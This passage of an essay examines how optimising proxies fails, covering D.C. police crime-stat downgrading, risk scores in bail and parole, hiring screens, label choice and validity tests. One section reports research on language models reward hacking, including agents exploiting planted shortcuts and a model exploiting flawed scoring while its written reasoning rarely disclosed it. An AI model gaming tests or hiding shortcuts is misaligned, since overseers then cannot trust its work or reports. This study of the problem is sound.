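| $y$ cut to 1 | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| $y$ cut to 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Both columns show proxy failure, because value eventually falls while the proxy is still rising. The last step is especially wasteful, since it lowers $y$ by a whole unit and raises $x$ by only 0.08. But someone who started at (2, 2) still ends up slightly better off. The compactness condition holds in both columns, so it doesn't distinguish them. The second machine does no net harm only because $y$ can't fall below zero.

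Neth also objects that compactness rules out too many cases. It can't hold if there is a limit to how bad things can get, because then every feasible state, however extreme, is worth at least that minimum. But proxy failure can still happen in a world with a worst possible outcome.

He proposes two conditions instead. *Minimal Balance* holds when, in every best possible state, at least one attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum. In that case, maximising the proxy can't produce the best outcome. The condition fails if, for example, $y$ is worth twice as much as $x$ and takes the same resources to produce. Putting everything into $y$ is then best, and a proxy that counts only $y$ does no harm.

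*Actual Balance* is a stronger condition. It requires that some missing attribute is above its minimum today, and that any possible state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then ends in a worse state than doing nothing. The best total with $y=0$ is 4.25, so the condition holds at (3, 3), where the total is 6, but not at (2, 2), where it is 4.

Suppose a police force tries to make as many arrests as possible with a fixed number of officer hours. Arrests have no value in themselves, but the first theorem still applies, because its proof only requires the proxy to rise with the number of arrests. Minimal Balance holds if the best possible force would do at least some work that doesn't lead to arrests, such as preventing burglaries, which hardly anyone would deny. Actual Balance holds if today's force already does something uncounted that the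 city can't do without. Keeping residents willing to call the police is a good candidate, since police would never hear about most burglaries otherwise. But a force that already neglects its uncounted work is closer to (2, 2), and pressure to make arrests might improve it.

The conditions apply better to how an employer rewards staff than to how it hires them. If a shop pays its staff only for sales, they may stop helping one another, and Actual Balance says the shop would do worse than it does now if nobody helped anyone. Choosing among applicants doesn't reduce their other qualities, so hiring on a score is mostly a case of selection.

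All of these results describe the end state of optimisation, not how quickly an optimiser reaches it. They also assume that the optimiser can keep moving resources until none are left to move. A police chief has much less control than that, and budget limits, a court or opposition from the mayor would stop many forces before that point.

### Downgraded crimes in Washington

Police can also change a crime count without changing how they respond to crime. In Campbell's example, burglars raised the clearance rate by confessing to extra offences. A supervisor can get a similar result by moving an offence into a different category.

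The most closely examined recent case is Washington, D.C., where the police department publishes a daily crime report that covers only nine kinds of felony. In late 2025, Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee interviewed eight police commanders for *Leadership Breakdown* (2025). One commander had reported a shooting that hit nobody as an assault with a dangerous weapon, which the daily report counts. A superior told the commander to record it as endangerment with a firearm, which the report leaves out. Another commander noticed that when residents came home to an open door and a missing television, officers were recording an unlawful entry and a theft instead of a burglary. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) adds an example from the department's own investigation, in which thefts were reportedly recorded as "taking property without a right", a misdemeanour.

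The commanders had to explain any rise in crime at briefings, which were held twice a week in person and three times a week by video. They said that the police chief, Pamela Smith, humiliated people who brought bad figures and moved some of them to other jobs. They described pressure to keep the published count as low as possible, rather than a fixed numerical target.

The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) helps explain how this could go on. It cites research showing that people who both record crime data and answer for it have an incentive to influence it. In 2013, the department closed its independent unit for checking crime categories and never replaced it. Authorised users could change the category of an approved report without alerting the officer who wrote it, and nobody routinely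 reviewed the log of changes. Staff told the inspectors that supervisors had influenced categories to fit the trends they expected or wanted. The inspectors did not test whether the published figures were accurate, so their report does not establish how much downgrading took place.

Whether D.C. police managers manipulated crime statistics remains in dispute. The department put 13 officials on leave in May 2026, according to WTOP's *Multiple high-ranking DC police leaders placed on leave after crime stats probe* (2026). A lawyer for one captain facing dismissal said the department was accusing some managers of manipulation when they had only corrected mistakes (Gathright and Davies, *Multiple D.C. police leaders face firing, some tied to crime stats probe*). The police union points out that violent crime in 2024 fell by 28% in the city's figures but rose by nearly 2% in the FBI's.

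The inspector general warns against comparing those two sets of figures directly. The city counts incidents, while the FBI counts victims and includes reports from other agencies. An attack with pepper spray may be a simple assault under the city's law but is an aggravated assault in the FBI's system. These differences explain why the totals don't match, but they explain less convincingly why one total fell by more than a quarter while the other rose.

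There is good evidence that crime did fall, however. A homicide is hard to record as a lesser crime, and SAN's *Top DC police brass on leave after crime stat controversy* reports that the city had 274 homicides in 2023, 187 in 2024 and 128 in 2025. Democratic staff on the House Oversight Committee replied in *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration’s Attacks* that every commander had testified to a sustained decrease.

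Both sides could be right. Suppose a city has 1,000 serious assaults one year and 900 the next, and the share that officers record in a published category drops from 90% to 70%. The published count falls from 900 to 630, so the city would announce a 30% fall in serious assaults when the actual fall was 10%.

A badly wrong figure doesn't prove that anyone manipulated it. Police in State College, Pennsylvania, reported 67 rapes between 2013 and 2021 and later accepted that there had been 321. They had kept using an old definition of rape after the FBI broadened it in 2013. The police chief told Spotlight PA for *The inside story of how State College police underreported 100s of rapes* (2026) that this was not intentional.

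Washington's interim chief, Jeffery Carroll, told reporters that the department uses crime statistics every day to decide where to send officers. If some districts record burglaries as unlawful entries, a department that uses a map of burglaries will direct patrols away from those districts. This label bias is harder to correct than a stable difference in catch rates because it changes with the pressure on supervisors, so a correction based on last year's records may be wrong for this year's.

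### Applications written for the software

Applicants have long written what they think an employer wants to read. When software does the first round of screening, they can write for the software instead, and a language model can write the application in seconds.

Employers used to learn something from a carefully tailored letter because it took effort to write, but AI removed the need for that effort. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Galdin and Silbert, who used data from the job site Freelancer.com. They found that the widespread use of AI removed most of the information in written applications, and that high-ability workers were hired 19% less often as a result.

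In the selection example, this would reduce the correlation between score and ability. If it fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the average ability of the top 10% would fall from 0.88 to 0.35. Selecting only the top 1% wouldn't make up for the loss, because their average would be only 0.53.

Help with writing doesn't always distort a résumé, though. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which writing assistance improved résumés and increased hiring. A clear résumé may make it easier for an employer to see what an applicant can do.

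Xu and colleagues studied language models' tendency to prefer text they wrote. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI tools were common, and had several models, including GPT-4o, produce new versions. Each model then compared its own version with the original. By their measure, the major models' bias towards their own versions ranged from 67% to 82%, even after adjusting for the quality of the content. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. The results were less consistent when a model compared its own version with another model's.

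Pagan and colleagues tested newer models, and compared them only with each other. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of the models scored the applications from 1 to 10. When scored without CVs, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash gained the most, an average of 0.45 points, and letters by the small model Llama-3.1-8B lost the most, 0.53. When the evaluators also saw the candidate's CV, the largest average gain was only 0.12. By comparison, well-matched candidates scored 2.25 points more than moderately matched ones on their CVs alone.

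The effect is therefore small when the evaluator has other information, but it can still matter near the cut-off. In the worst combination of models, about two of 25 well-matched candidates lost their places because of the choice of writer alone. Every evaluator also marked down letters from the two models that can run free on a laptop, so the score partly measures whether an applicant pays for AI.

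Xu and colleagues found a larger effect, probably because the models had rewritten the whole résumé, whereas Pagan and colleagues varied only the letter. Both studies show how applicants can raise a score, but neither followed real hires, so they don't show how much worse an employer's hires would be.

### Language models that find the shortcut

Companies that build language models face the same problem. A developer can't directly measure whether a chatbot's answers are helpful, so it asks people which of two answers they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. For programming, developers often reward code that passes a set of tests, although they want code that works.

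In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when training continues for too long. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The scores given by the large model rose and then fell, while those given by the smaller models kept rising. Neth points out that these curves resemble those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example.

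AI researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system exploits a shortcut that meets "the formal requirements of a task while violating its intended objective" (*Hack-Verifiable Environments*, 2026). Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) define it more exactly. They start with a proxy that is correlated with the true reward under some ordinary way of behaving. Reward hacking occurs if optimising that proxy gives a lower true reward than the ordinary behaviour did. Like Actual Balance, this definition compares the result with a starting point rather than with the best possible outcome.

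To detect reward hacking, researchers need a measure that the system was not optimising. *SpecBench* (2026) gives a coding agent one set of tests and keeps another hidden. For a database program, the visible tests check each command separately. A program that works passes both sets, so the benchmark measures reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates. An agent that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 35 percentage points.

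*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks and tells agents to raise a public score. The instructions forbid using the test answers directly, but nothing prevents it. Its seven agents include Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

An agent may also take a shortcut without disclosing it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues trained a model on tasks with deliberate flaws in the scoring. The model learned to exploit the flaws in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the tasks its written reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

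### How far a risk score resembles a language model

A rearrest score and a coding agent both have an objective that leaves out the target. People can discover the gap between objective and target only with a separate measure. Hidden tests serve roughly the same purpose for code as the victim survey does for arrests, but they are imperfect too, since a program can pass all of them and still fail its users.

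A risk score learns from a fixed list of past cases, and optimising its formula cannot change whether police arrested somebody ten years ago. Training it to predict rearrest better can still make it worse at predicting crime, as adding neighbourhood did in the example from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues. But once the score predicts rearrest as well as the features allow, more computing power cannot improve it, and the gap between proxy and target stops growing.

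A language model in training produces new answers, and training reinforces whatever raises the reward. Some may be unlike anything the raters or test writers considered when they designed the reward. A more capable system can search more widely, so it is more likely to find a high-scoring answer that nobody wanted.

The people who use a risk score can search like this, although the score itself can't. Suppose a parole board has to reduce the rearrest rate among the people it releases. It could release people who are less likely to commit crimes, or people returning to the town where police catch only a quarter of reoffenders.

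## What an accurate prediction leaves out of the goal

Suppose a parole board trained its risk score on a complete record of who reoffended, including the crimes police never solved. The label would match the target, and the board could no longer improve its figures by releasing people to a town where police make fewer arrests. But even if the score predicted reoffending perfectly, the board would still have to decide how much time in prison is worth imposing to prevent a crime, whether supervision would help a particular person, and which crimes matter most.

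### Goals missing from the label

Ludwig and Mullainathan use the term *omitted payoff bias* for the error that arises when an algorithm predicts one outcome but the decision should also depend on other outcomes. The term comes from their New York bail study with Kleinberg.

An accurate risk score covers most of what a judge has to consider at a bail hearing, but only a small part of what matters at sentencing. At a bail hearing, the law usually requires the judge to consider whether the defendant will return to court or commit a crime before trial. At sentencing, the judge also weighs blame, remorse, the defendant's circumstances and what the crime deserves.

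Even in a bail decision, a prediction of crime leaves out the harm that detention does to the person jailed. The law professor Megan Stevenson helped run a survey that asked people how much time in jail would be as bad as being the victim of a crime. She told Common Law, a podcast from the University of Virginia's law school, that the median respondent equated a burglary with one day in jail, a robbery with three days and a serious assault with a month.

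These answers allow crime and detention to be compared in the same unit. In an invented example, a court ranks 1,000 defendants accurately by risk and holds the riskiest for 30 days.

| | Detain the riskiest 50 | Detain the riskiest 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Burglaries by people released | 30 | 20 |
| Robberies by people released | 12 | 8 |
| Serious assaults by people released | 10 | 6 |
| Harm of these crimes, in days of jail | 366 | 224 |
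| Days that defendants spend in jail | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| Total harm | 1,866 | 4,724 |

A court that looked only at crime would choose the stricter rule, which prevents 18 more crimes. By the survey's values, those crimes are as bad as 142 days in jail, but preventing them takes 3,000 days in jail. The stricter rule would be better only if crime were about 21 times as bad, relative to jail, as the respondents thought.

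The survey's values are rough, because most people have to imagine both detention and burglary, and a burglary also frightens the neighbours. But a court that ignores the harm of detention in effect values it at zero, which is harder to defend than any of the survey's answers.

If detention harmed everyone equally, the court could keep its ranking and move the cut-off. In reality the harm varies. Write $p(x)$ for a defendant's chance of committing a crime if released, $c$ for the harm of that crime and $h(x)$ for the harm of detention. Counting only these harms, the court should detain the defendant if

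$$c\,p(x)>h(x)$$

Suppose $c$ is 60. A single mother has a 30% risk, but she would lose her children if jailed, so $h$ is 25. Another defendant has a 20% risk and would lose little, so $h$ is 10. The court should release the mother, because $0.3 \times 60 = 18$ is less than 25, and detain the other defendant, because $0.2 \times 60 = 12$ is more than 10. No cut-off on the risk score can produce that result, because any cut-off that detains the second defendant also detains the mother.

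The same omission can mislead researchers who compare an algorithm with judges. If they check only the outcome the algorithm predicts, it may wrongly appear to do better than the judges. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the working-paper version of the New York study, argue that researchers need to specify everything the decision-maker values. Besides missed court dates and rearrest, they checked racial disparities, on which their algorithm also did better than the judges. According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, few researchers check so widely. Some of the New York comparisons also held the number of people in jail constant, which accounts for the average harm of detention but not for differences like the one between the two defendants.

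Employers have more goals than courts, and most of them are harder to record. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that hires salespeople by predicting how much each will sell. Suppose one candidate would sell 120 units a month but poach customers from five colleagues, each of whom would then sell six fewer. Another would sell 100 and get on with everyone. An accurate prediction of individual sales ranks the first candidate higher, but that candidate would add only 90 units to the company's total, 10 fewer than the second.

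Ludwig and Mullainathan go further and treat most algorithmic bias as omitted payoff bias. They argue that society wants fairness as well as accuracy, but designers pursue only accuracy and so train on data such as arrests for minor offences, where police have the most discretion. This stretches the term too far, because a designer who cares about fairness may still train on biased arrest data when the files contain nothing better.

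### Risk and the effect of supervision

In Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), *Prediction Policy Problems*, the authors compare two decisions about rain. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because umbrellas don't affect the weather. Someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. If $X_0$ is the decision, $Y$ the outcome and $\pi$ the payoff, then

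$$\frac{d\pi(X_0,Y)}{dX_0}=\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial X_0}(Y)+\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}$$

The first term is the direct value of the decision, which depends on $Y$ and so requires a prediction. The second is the value of the decision's effect on $Y$, which requires knowledge of cause and effect. The second term is zero for umbrellas, and the first is zero for rain dances.

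Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement, which helps only patients who live long enough to enjoy the new joint. Among the riskiest tenth of patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, 24% died between one month and a year after the operation. Giving those operations to healthier patients seems better, unless the sicker patients stood to benefit more. They found no sign of that, since doctor visits for joint pain, physiotherapy and joint injections did not vary significantly with predicted risk. So even their main example needed some evidence about who benefits, in addition to a prediction of who would die.

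They also count bail as an umbrella problem. This is reasonable when the choice is between jail and release, because a defendant in jail can't skip court. Supervised release is more like the rain dance, because its conditions, which can include an electronic tag, regular appointments or counselling, are meant to change what the defendant does.

Let $Y(0)$ be 1 if a defendant would miss court without supervision, and $Y(1)$ be 1 if the same defendant would miss court with it. A risk score estimates $P(Y(0)=1\mid x)$, but the benefit of supervision is

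$$P(Y(0)=1\mid x)-P(Y(1)=1\mid x)$$

The next table is also invented. It shows three groups of 100 defendants whose risks a court knows exactly.

| Group | Miss court without supervision | Miss court with supervision | Missed dates prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stable home or phone | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| Changing work shifts | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Steady job and home | 10 | 8 | 2 |

Weekly appointments do little for people who can't keep appointments, but a reminder helps people who lose track of dates. If a court with 100 places chose people by risk, it would fill those places with people who can't keep appointments and prevent one missed court date. The people who lose track of dates would be the best choice, and even the lowest-risk group would benefit more than the highest-risk group.

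*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* examines Cook County, Illinois, which for a time recommended supervised release, mainly electronic monitoring, for defendants with high scores on the Public Safety Assessment. Monitoring reduced missed court dates slightly more for riskier defendants, the opposite of the pattern in the invented table. But its estimated effect was larger for non-Hispanic White defendants than for Black or Hispanic defendants, so ranking defendants by risk would still differ from ranking them by benefit. The researchers consider this analysis too limited to support a policy.

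The mismatch is clearer in unemployment insurance. An American programme scored claimants from 1 to 20 on how long they would probably stay on benefits, and required high scorers to use employment and training services. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* describes a 2003 study by Black and colleagues, which found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. The prediction model was better than those in other states, so poor forecasting was not the main problem.

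There are still decent reasons to choose people by risk. A city may want to help the worst-off first even if others would gain more. Risk is also far easier to estimate than the benefit of help, because nobody can observe the same defendant both with and without supervision. Estimating the benefit takes a randomised trial, or an assumption that supervised and unsupervised people with similar records are otherwise alike. If help works for nearly everyone who needs it, risk is a good enough guide. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* suggests that this may be true of large cash payments to people in Los Angeles County whom a model identifies as likely to become homeless.

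### When people disagree about the target

People often disagree about what the goal is, unlike in the cases so far, where the goals were agreed but hard to combine or to influence. One manager may define merit in a programmer as writing good code now, another as the capacity to improve over five years, and a third as making the rest of the team better. At the retail chain with the "Nine Box" ratings, the choice between such definitions could decide whether women or men looked stronger.

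"Public safety" is also imprecise. Wang and colleagues point out that police may want to issue as many speeding tickets as possible while the public wants safer roads. A less obvious example comes from bail research. When Ludwig and Mullainathan explain how to evaluate an algorithm, they count a detained defendant as committing no crimes before trial, so the comparison leaves out assaults on other prisoners. Anyone who thinks that public safety includes the safety of people in jail would want a different label.

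Better measurement can reduce such disputes. If all three managers' definitions rank the same applicants highest, the firm doesn't need to choose a definition. But when the rankings differ, the firm has to decide how much present skill to give up for future growth, and no amount of data can settle that.

If the court or employer doesn't choose, the developer does. Ludwig and Mullainathan observe that the most widely used risk tools serve many jurisdictions and don't reflect the preferences of any one of them. Wang and colleagues add that government agencies often don't realise they are delegating policy when they buy such a tool.

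### How data scientists choose a label

Developers tend to start from the data they already have. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they had chosen what their models should predict. The interviewees also worked through an imaginary project, such as finding students who were "academically at-risk".

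They balanced five considerations: whether the label measured the right thing, how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, what resources it would need, and whether it would work in other places. They were flexible about the first and often strict about the second, the only one of the five with a convenient standard score. One of them would go ahead with a project only if the model reached 0.7 on a common measure of accuracy, where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

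Another interviewee wanted to predict complications of diabetes and first used a heart condition as the label. That proved hard to predict, so the interviewee switched to kidney function, which was easier partly because it was closely related to blood measurements already among the features. The interviewee said this would have been a bigger concern in a clinic than in a project that only demonstrated a method. Still, if developers discard labels that are hard to predict, a high accuracy figure partly reflects their choice of label.

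To measure "academic work ethic", one data scientist predicted students' school grades from their test scores and subtracted the predicted grades from the actual ones. Suppose Ana has higher test scores than Ben, so the model predicts an average grade of 3.6 for her and 3.0 for him. If Ana gets 3.4 and Ben gets 3.2, Ben has the better work ethic by this measure, even though Ana's grades are higher. The measure was informative, since students with low values were more willing to copy homework, and it correlated with later dropout. But a student who works evenings to support a family could have the same low value as one who is lazy.

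Only one interviewee described abandoning a project over a flaw in the label. The model was meant to find patients at risk of coeliac disease in a general clinic, and it predicted test results well. Then its developer realised that doctors had tested only people who already looked ill, an example of the selective labels problem.

Guerdan and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks, so their interviews can't show how common these habits are. Nobody they interviewed worked on policing or hiring, but police departments and employers also build models from records they keep for other purposes, so they probably face the same pressures.

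### Against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues think problems like these undermine a whole class of systems, those that use *predictive optimisation*. They define this as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. The definition excludes PredPol, which forecasts where crime will happen, and hiring models that only imitate recruiters' past decisions.

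They illustrate the idea with an imaginary American state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk. Accidents fall at first. But the model uses speeding violations as a proxy for risk and favours rich neighbourhoods, so some families move to improve their children's chances. Parents also can't plan ahead, as they could under the old age limit, because nobody knows when a child will qualify. No one had thought to include ease of planning in the label.

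The argument rests on seven objections. Three are the gap between prediction and intervention, the gap between label and target, and gaming by the people a system scores. The other four are that training data rarely match the population where a system is used, that social outcomes are hard to predict, that error rates differ between groups, and that people can't effectively challenge a decision. The objection about the difficulty of prediction draws on research in which people with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted recidivism about as well as COMPAS, as did a simple formula with two inputs.

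Wang and colleagues argue that predictive systems fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their developers promise. They say the usual remedies remove the advantages that made the systems attractive. Letting people contest decisions requires staff to explain and review them, which uses up the savings. Measuring the effect of an intervention can take years and requires local data, so a vendor can no longer sell the same product everywhere. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise, and offer 27 questions for developers to answer before deployment.

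They tested the seven objections against eight systems, including COMPAS and HireVue, which predicts job performance. They report concrete evidence in 22 of the 56 combinations and partial or circumstantial evidence in the other 34. Much of the partial evidence comes from similar systems or their own analysis, which they attribute to companies' secrecy rather than to weak objections. They may be right, but relying on such evidence makes the table less conclusive than its lack of empty cells suggests. COMPAS, the leading example, is also an awkward fit, since Ludwig and Mullainathan describe it as largely a product of human judgement and not machine learning at all, though most of the objections would apply to any formula.

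The more serious weakness is the standard of comparison, because a system can fall short of its developer's advertising and still make better decisions than the people it replaces. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative causes serious harm. But they suggest alternatives, including simple eligibility rules, helping defendants get to court, and choosing by lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard.

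### The human alternative

Ludwig and Mullainathan had already argued in 2021 that algorithms should be compared with people. In one study they cite, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, predicted in the late 1970s whether 960 defendants would reoffend, and the correlation between their predictions and what happened over the next 20 years was only about 0.2. Irrelevant factors also sway judges. Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after unexpected losses by the state university's football team, and a temperature rise of 10 degrees made immigration judges 7% less likely to rule for the applicant.

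Judges and recruiters also leave out goals and hold disputed ideas of merit, but they rarely write them down. Finding bias among recruiters takes elaborate experiments with fictitious résumés, and Ludwig and Mullainathan say that two decades of publicity for such experiments changed little. An algorithm is easier to test on thousands of cases and easier to change. These advantages depend on access, though, and outsiders can't inspect the formula behind COMPAS. Wang and colleagues object that adjusting an algorithm's error rates doesn't change the conditions that made outcomes differ between groups.

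The two sides agree about much of the algorithms' record. Ludwig and Mullainathan call it disappointing because many tools in use are no more accurate than people or have no effect on outcomes. They blame poor design, and complain that algorithms, unlike new medicines, don't have to pass trials before use. In a later paper with a co-author, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) calculated that algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education could bring large benefits at no net cost to the government. They argued for developing and testing more algorithms, and explicitly not for expanding these ones. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the flaws can be fixed and who should have to prove it.

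The most useful evidence for a particular court would be a comparison of its decisions with and without the tool, since an accurate score can have unexpected effects once a judge sees it. Albright, an economist, studied bail in Kentucky, where judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases, perhaps because they protected judges from blame if a released defendant was later rearrested for violence. The recommendations also widened the gap between Black and White defendants with identical scores because some judges followed them more than others, an effect that an audit of the scores alone would have missed.

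The comparison should cover crime, court appearances, time in jail and racial gaps, and include cheaper options such as reminders or a short list of rules. If the tool does better on all four outcomes, it is hard to argue that it fails at its intended purpose, although defendants would still need a way to challenge the information about them. If it does no better than reminders, its cost and opacity are enough to reject it. If it reduces crime but keeps more people in jail, whether it is an improvement depends on how much harm a day in jail does, and the court or the legislature has to put a value on that harm.

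## How the gap can be tested and narrowed

The simplest way to measure the gap between a proxy and a target is to record both for the same people. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues did this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) for software that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues later used an artificial version of the same data to test whether leaving out features helps.

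### When both are on file

The programme gives patients with complex illnesses more attention from nurses and more appointments. The software predicts each patient's medical spending for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, and does not use race. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

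The score looked fair when checked against spending. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

Hospitals and doctors spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach even for insured people, and that Black patients may trust doctors less or get worse treatment from them.

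To estimate how much the bias mattered, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This calculation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no hospital knows in advance. For a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in the label they were trained to predict.

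| Label | Black share of top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models were reasonably good at finding both expensive patients and sick ones, so a developer could have defended any of the labels. Yet the choice of label nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black.

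The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors had corrected much less of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

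The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so if Black patients get less care, the count probably understates how much sicker they are. The sickest patients may also not benefit most from the programme.

A parole board can't run this check, because it would need to know which of the people it released had committed crimes that police never solved. The victim survey can't identify these people, because many victims don't know who the offender was. Confidential interviews with released people come closer, but they depend on honest answers. Employers are better able to run the check, at least for jobs such as sales where they can measure some of the work.

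### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and depression. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that developers should borrow psychologists' methods. They call such a thing a *construct* and warn that people tend to confuse it with its measure. COMPAS is an example, because its documentation defines recidivism itself as a new arrest within two years.

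Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure, while reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements agree. A bathroom scale that always adds three kilos is reliable but not valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a paper on using language models as judges, summarises Jacobs and Wallach's framework, which divides construct validity into seven parts. Five are especially useful for risk scores and hiring tools.

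| Part | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the measure cover everything relevant? | Rearrest leaves out crimes that police never solve. |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | Arrests for violence roughly match victims' descriptions of offenders by race, but drug arrests don't match surveys of drug use. |
| Discriminant validity | Does it avoid measuring something else? | Speeding tickets partly measure where police look for speeding. |
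| Predictive validity | Does it predict related outcomes? | The retail chain's potential ratings underestimated women's later performance. |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what people already know? | The sudden jump in the share of robberies reported to police was implausible. |

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains that validity is a matter of degree and depends on the context. Arrests for murder may be valid enough to compare groups within a state even if arrests for robbery are not. Jacobs and Wallach separate disputes about how to measure a construct from disputes about what it means, such as the managers' disagreement about merit.

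### A statistical test of discriminant validity

Coston (2026) turned one of these parts into a statistical test in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. The test checks whether a score predicts an acceptable outcome better than an outcome it should not be tracking. For COMPAS, the acceptable outcome was rearrest within two years, and one of the comparison outcomes was being under 25. Age is one of the strongest predictors of rearrest, so Coston wanted to know whether COMPAS does more than pick out young people.

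The test first converts each score into two probabilities, the chance of rearrest and the chance that the person is under 25. It fits these conversions on a separate part of the data. For each person $i$ it then calculates the difference between the two prediction errors:

$$\Delta_i=\ell(\text{under 25}_i)-\ell(\text{rearrest}_i)$$

The starting assumption is that the score predicts age at least as well as it predicts rearrest, so $\Delta_i$ is zero or negative on average. The score passes only if the differences are positive often enough, and by a large enough amount, to make that assumption implausible.

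COMPAS did not pass the test. The p-value was about 1, so the data gave no reason to reject the assumption. A second comparison, which used being Black instead of being under 25, gave a p-value of 0.0255, just above the cut-off of 0.025. Coston stresses that failing the test is inconclusive, because a valid score can also fail.

The result for age is weaker than it looks, because rare outcomes are easier to predict with a small average error. Suppose 20% of defendants are under 25, police rearrest 45%, and the score is random. The conversion then gives everyone a 20% chance of being under 25 and a 45% chance of rearrest. The average squared error is 0.16 for age and about 0.25 for rearrest, so a useless score would appear to predict age better. Coston intended the conversion to correct for how common each outcome is, but it can't correct for this difference. In the COMPAS data, 31% of the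 highest-scoring quarter were under 25, and the share among all defendants must have been lower, because young people tended to score higher.

Coston's other example has the same problem. A model trained to predict law students' first-year grades failed the test when the comparison outcome was being White, which was true of 93% of the students. A second model, trained to hide race, failed just as clearly, even though it correlated less strongly with race (0.10) than with grades or passing the bar exam (0.14 to 0.21).

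A measure that doesn't depend on how common an outcome is gives better evidence. When one person was rearrested and another was not, COMPAS gave the rearrested person the higher score 70% of the time, counting ties as half. It gave a person under 25 a higher score than an older person 69% of the time. The score therefore separates young from old about as well as it separates the outcomes it is meant to predict. But young people may also reoffend more, in which case a good score would partly track age. A researcher could test whether COMPAS adds anything beyond age by checking how well it ranks people of the same age.

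Coston acknowledges that neither check tests whether rearrest measures crime. A score could easily pass both checks even if it predicted only where police patrol. A more relevant comparison outcome for label bias would be whether a defendant lives in a heavily policed district, with "heavily policed" defined so that about half the defendants live in one.

### How wrong would the label have to be?

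If nobody can measure the label error, a researcher can still use a *sensitivity analysis* to work out how large it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. For example, the rearrest rates in ProPublica's data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, which seem to show that the Black defendants reoffended more often.

Leaving wrongful arrests aside, a group's reoffending rate is its rearrest rate, $r$, divided by its catch rate, $c$. The difference in reoffending disappears or reverses if

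$$\frac{c_1}{c_2}\ \ge\ \frac{r_1}{r_2}=\frac{0.51}{0.39}\approx 1.31$$

If police caught 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the White ones, 60% of each group had reoffended.

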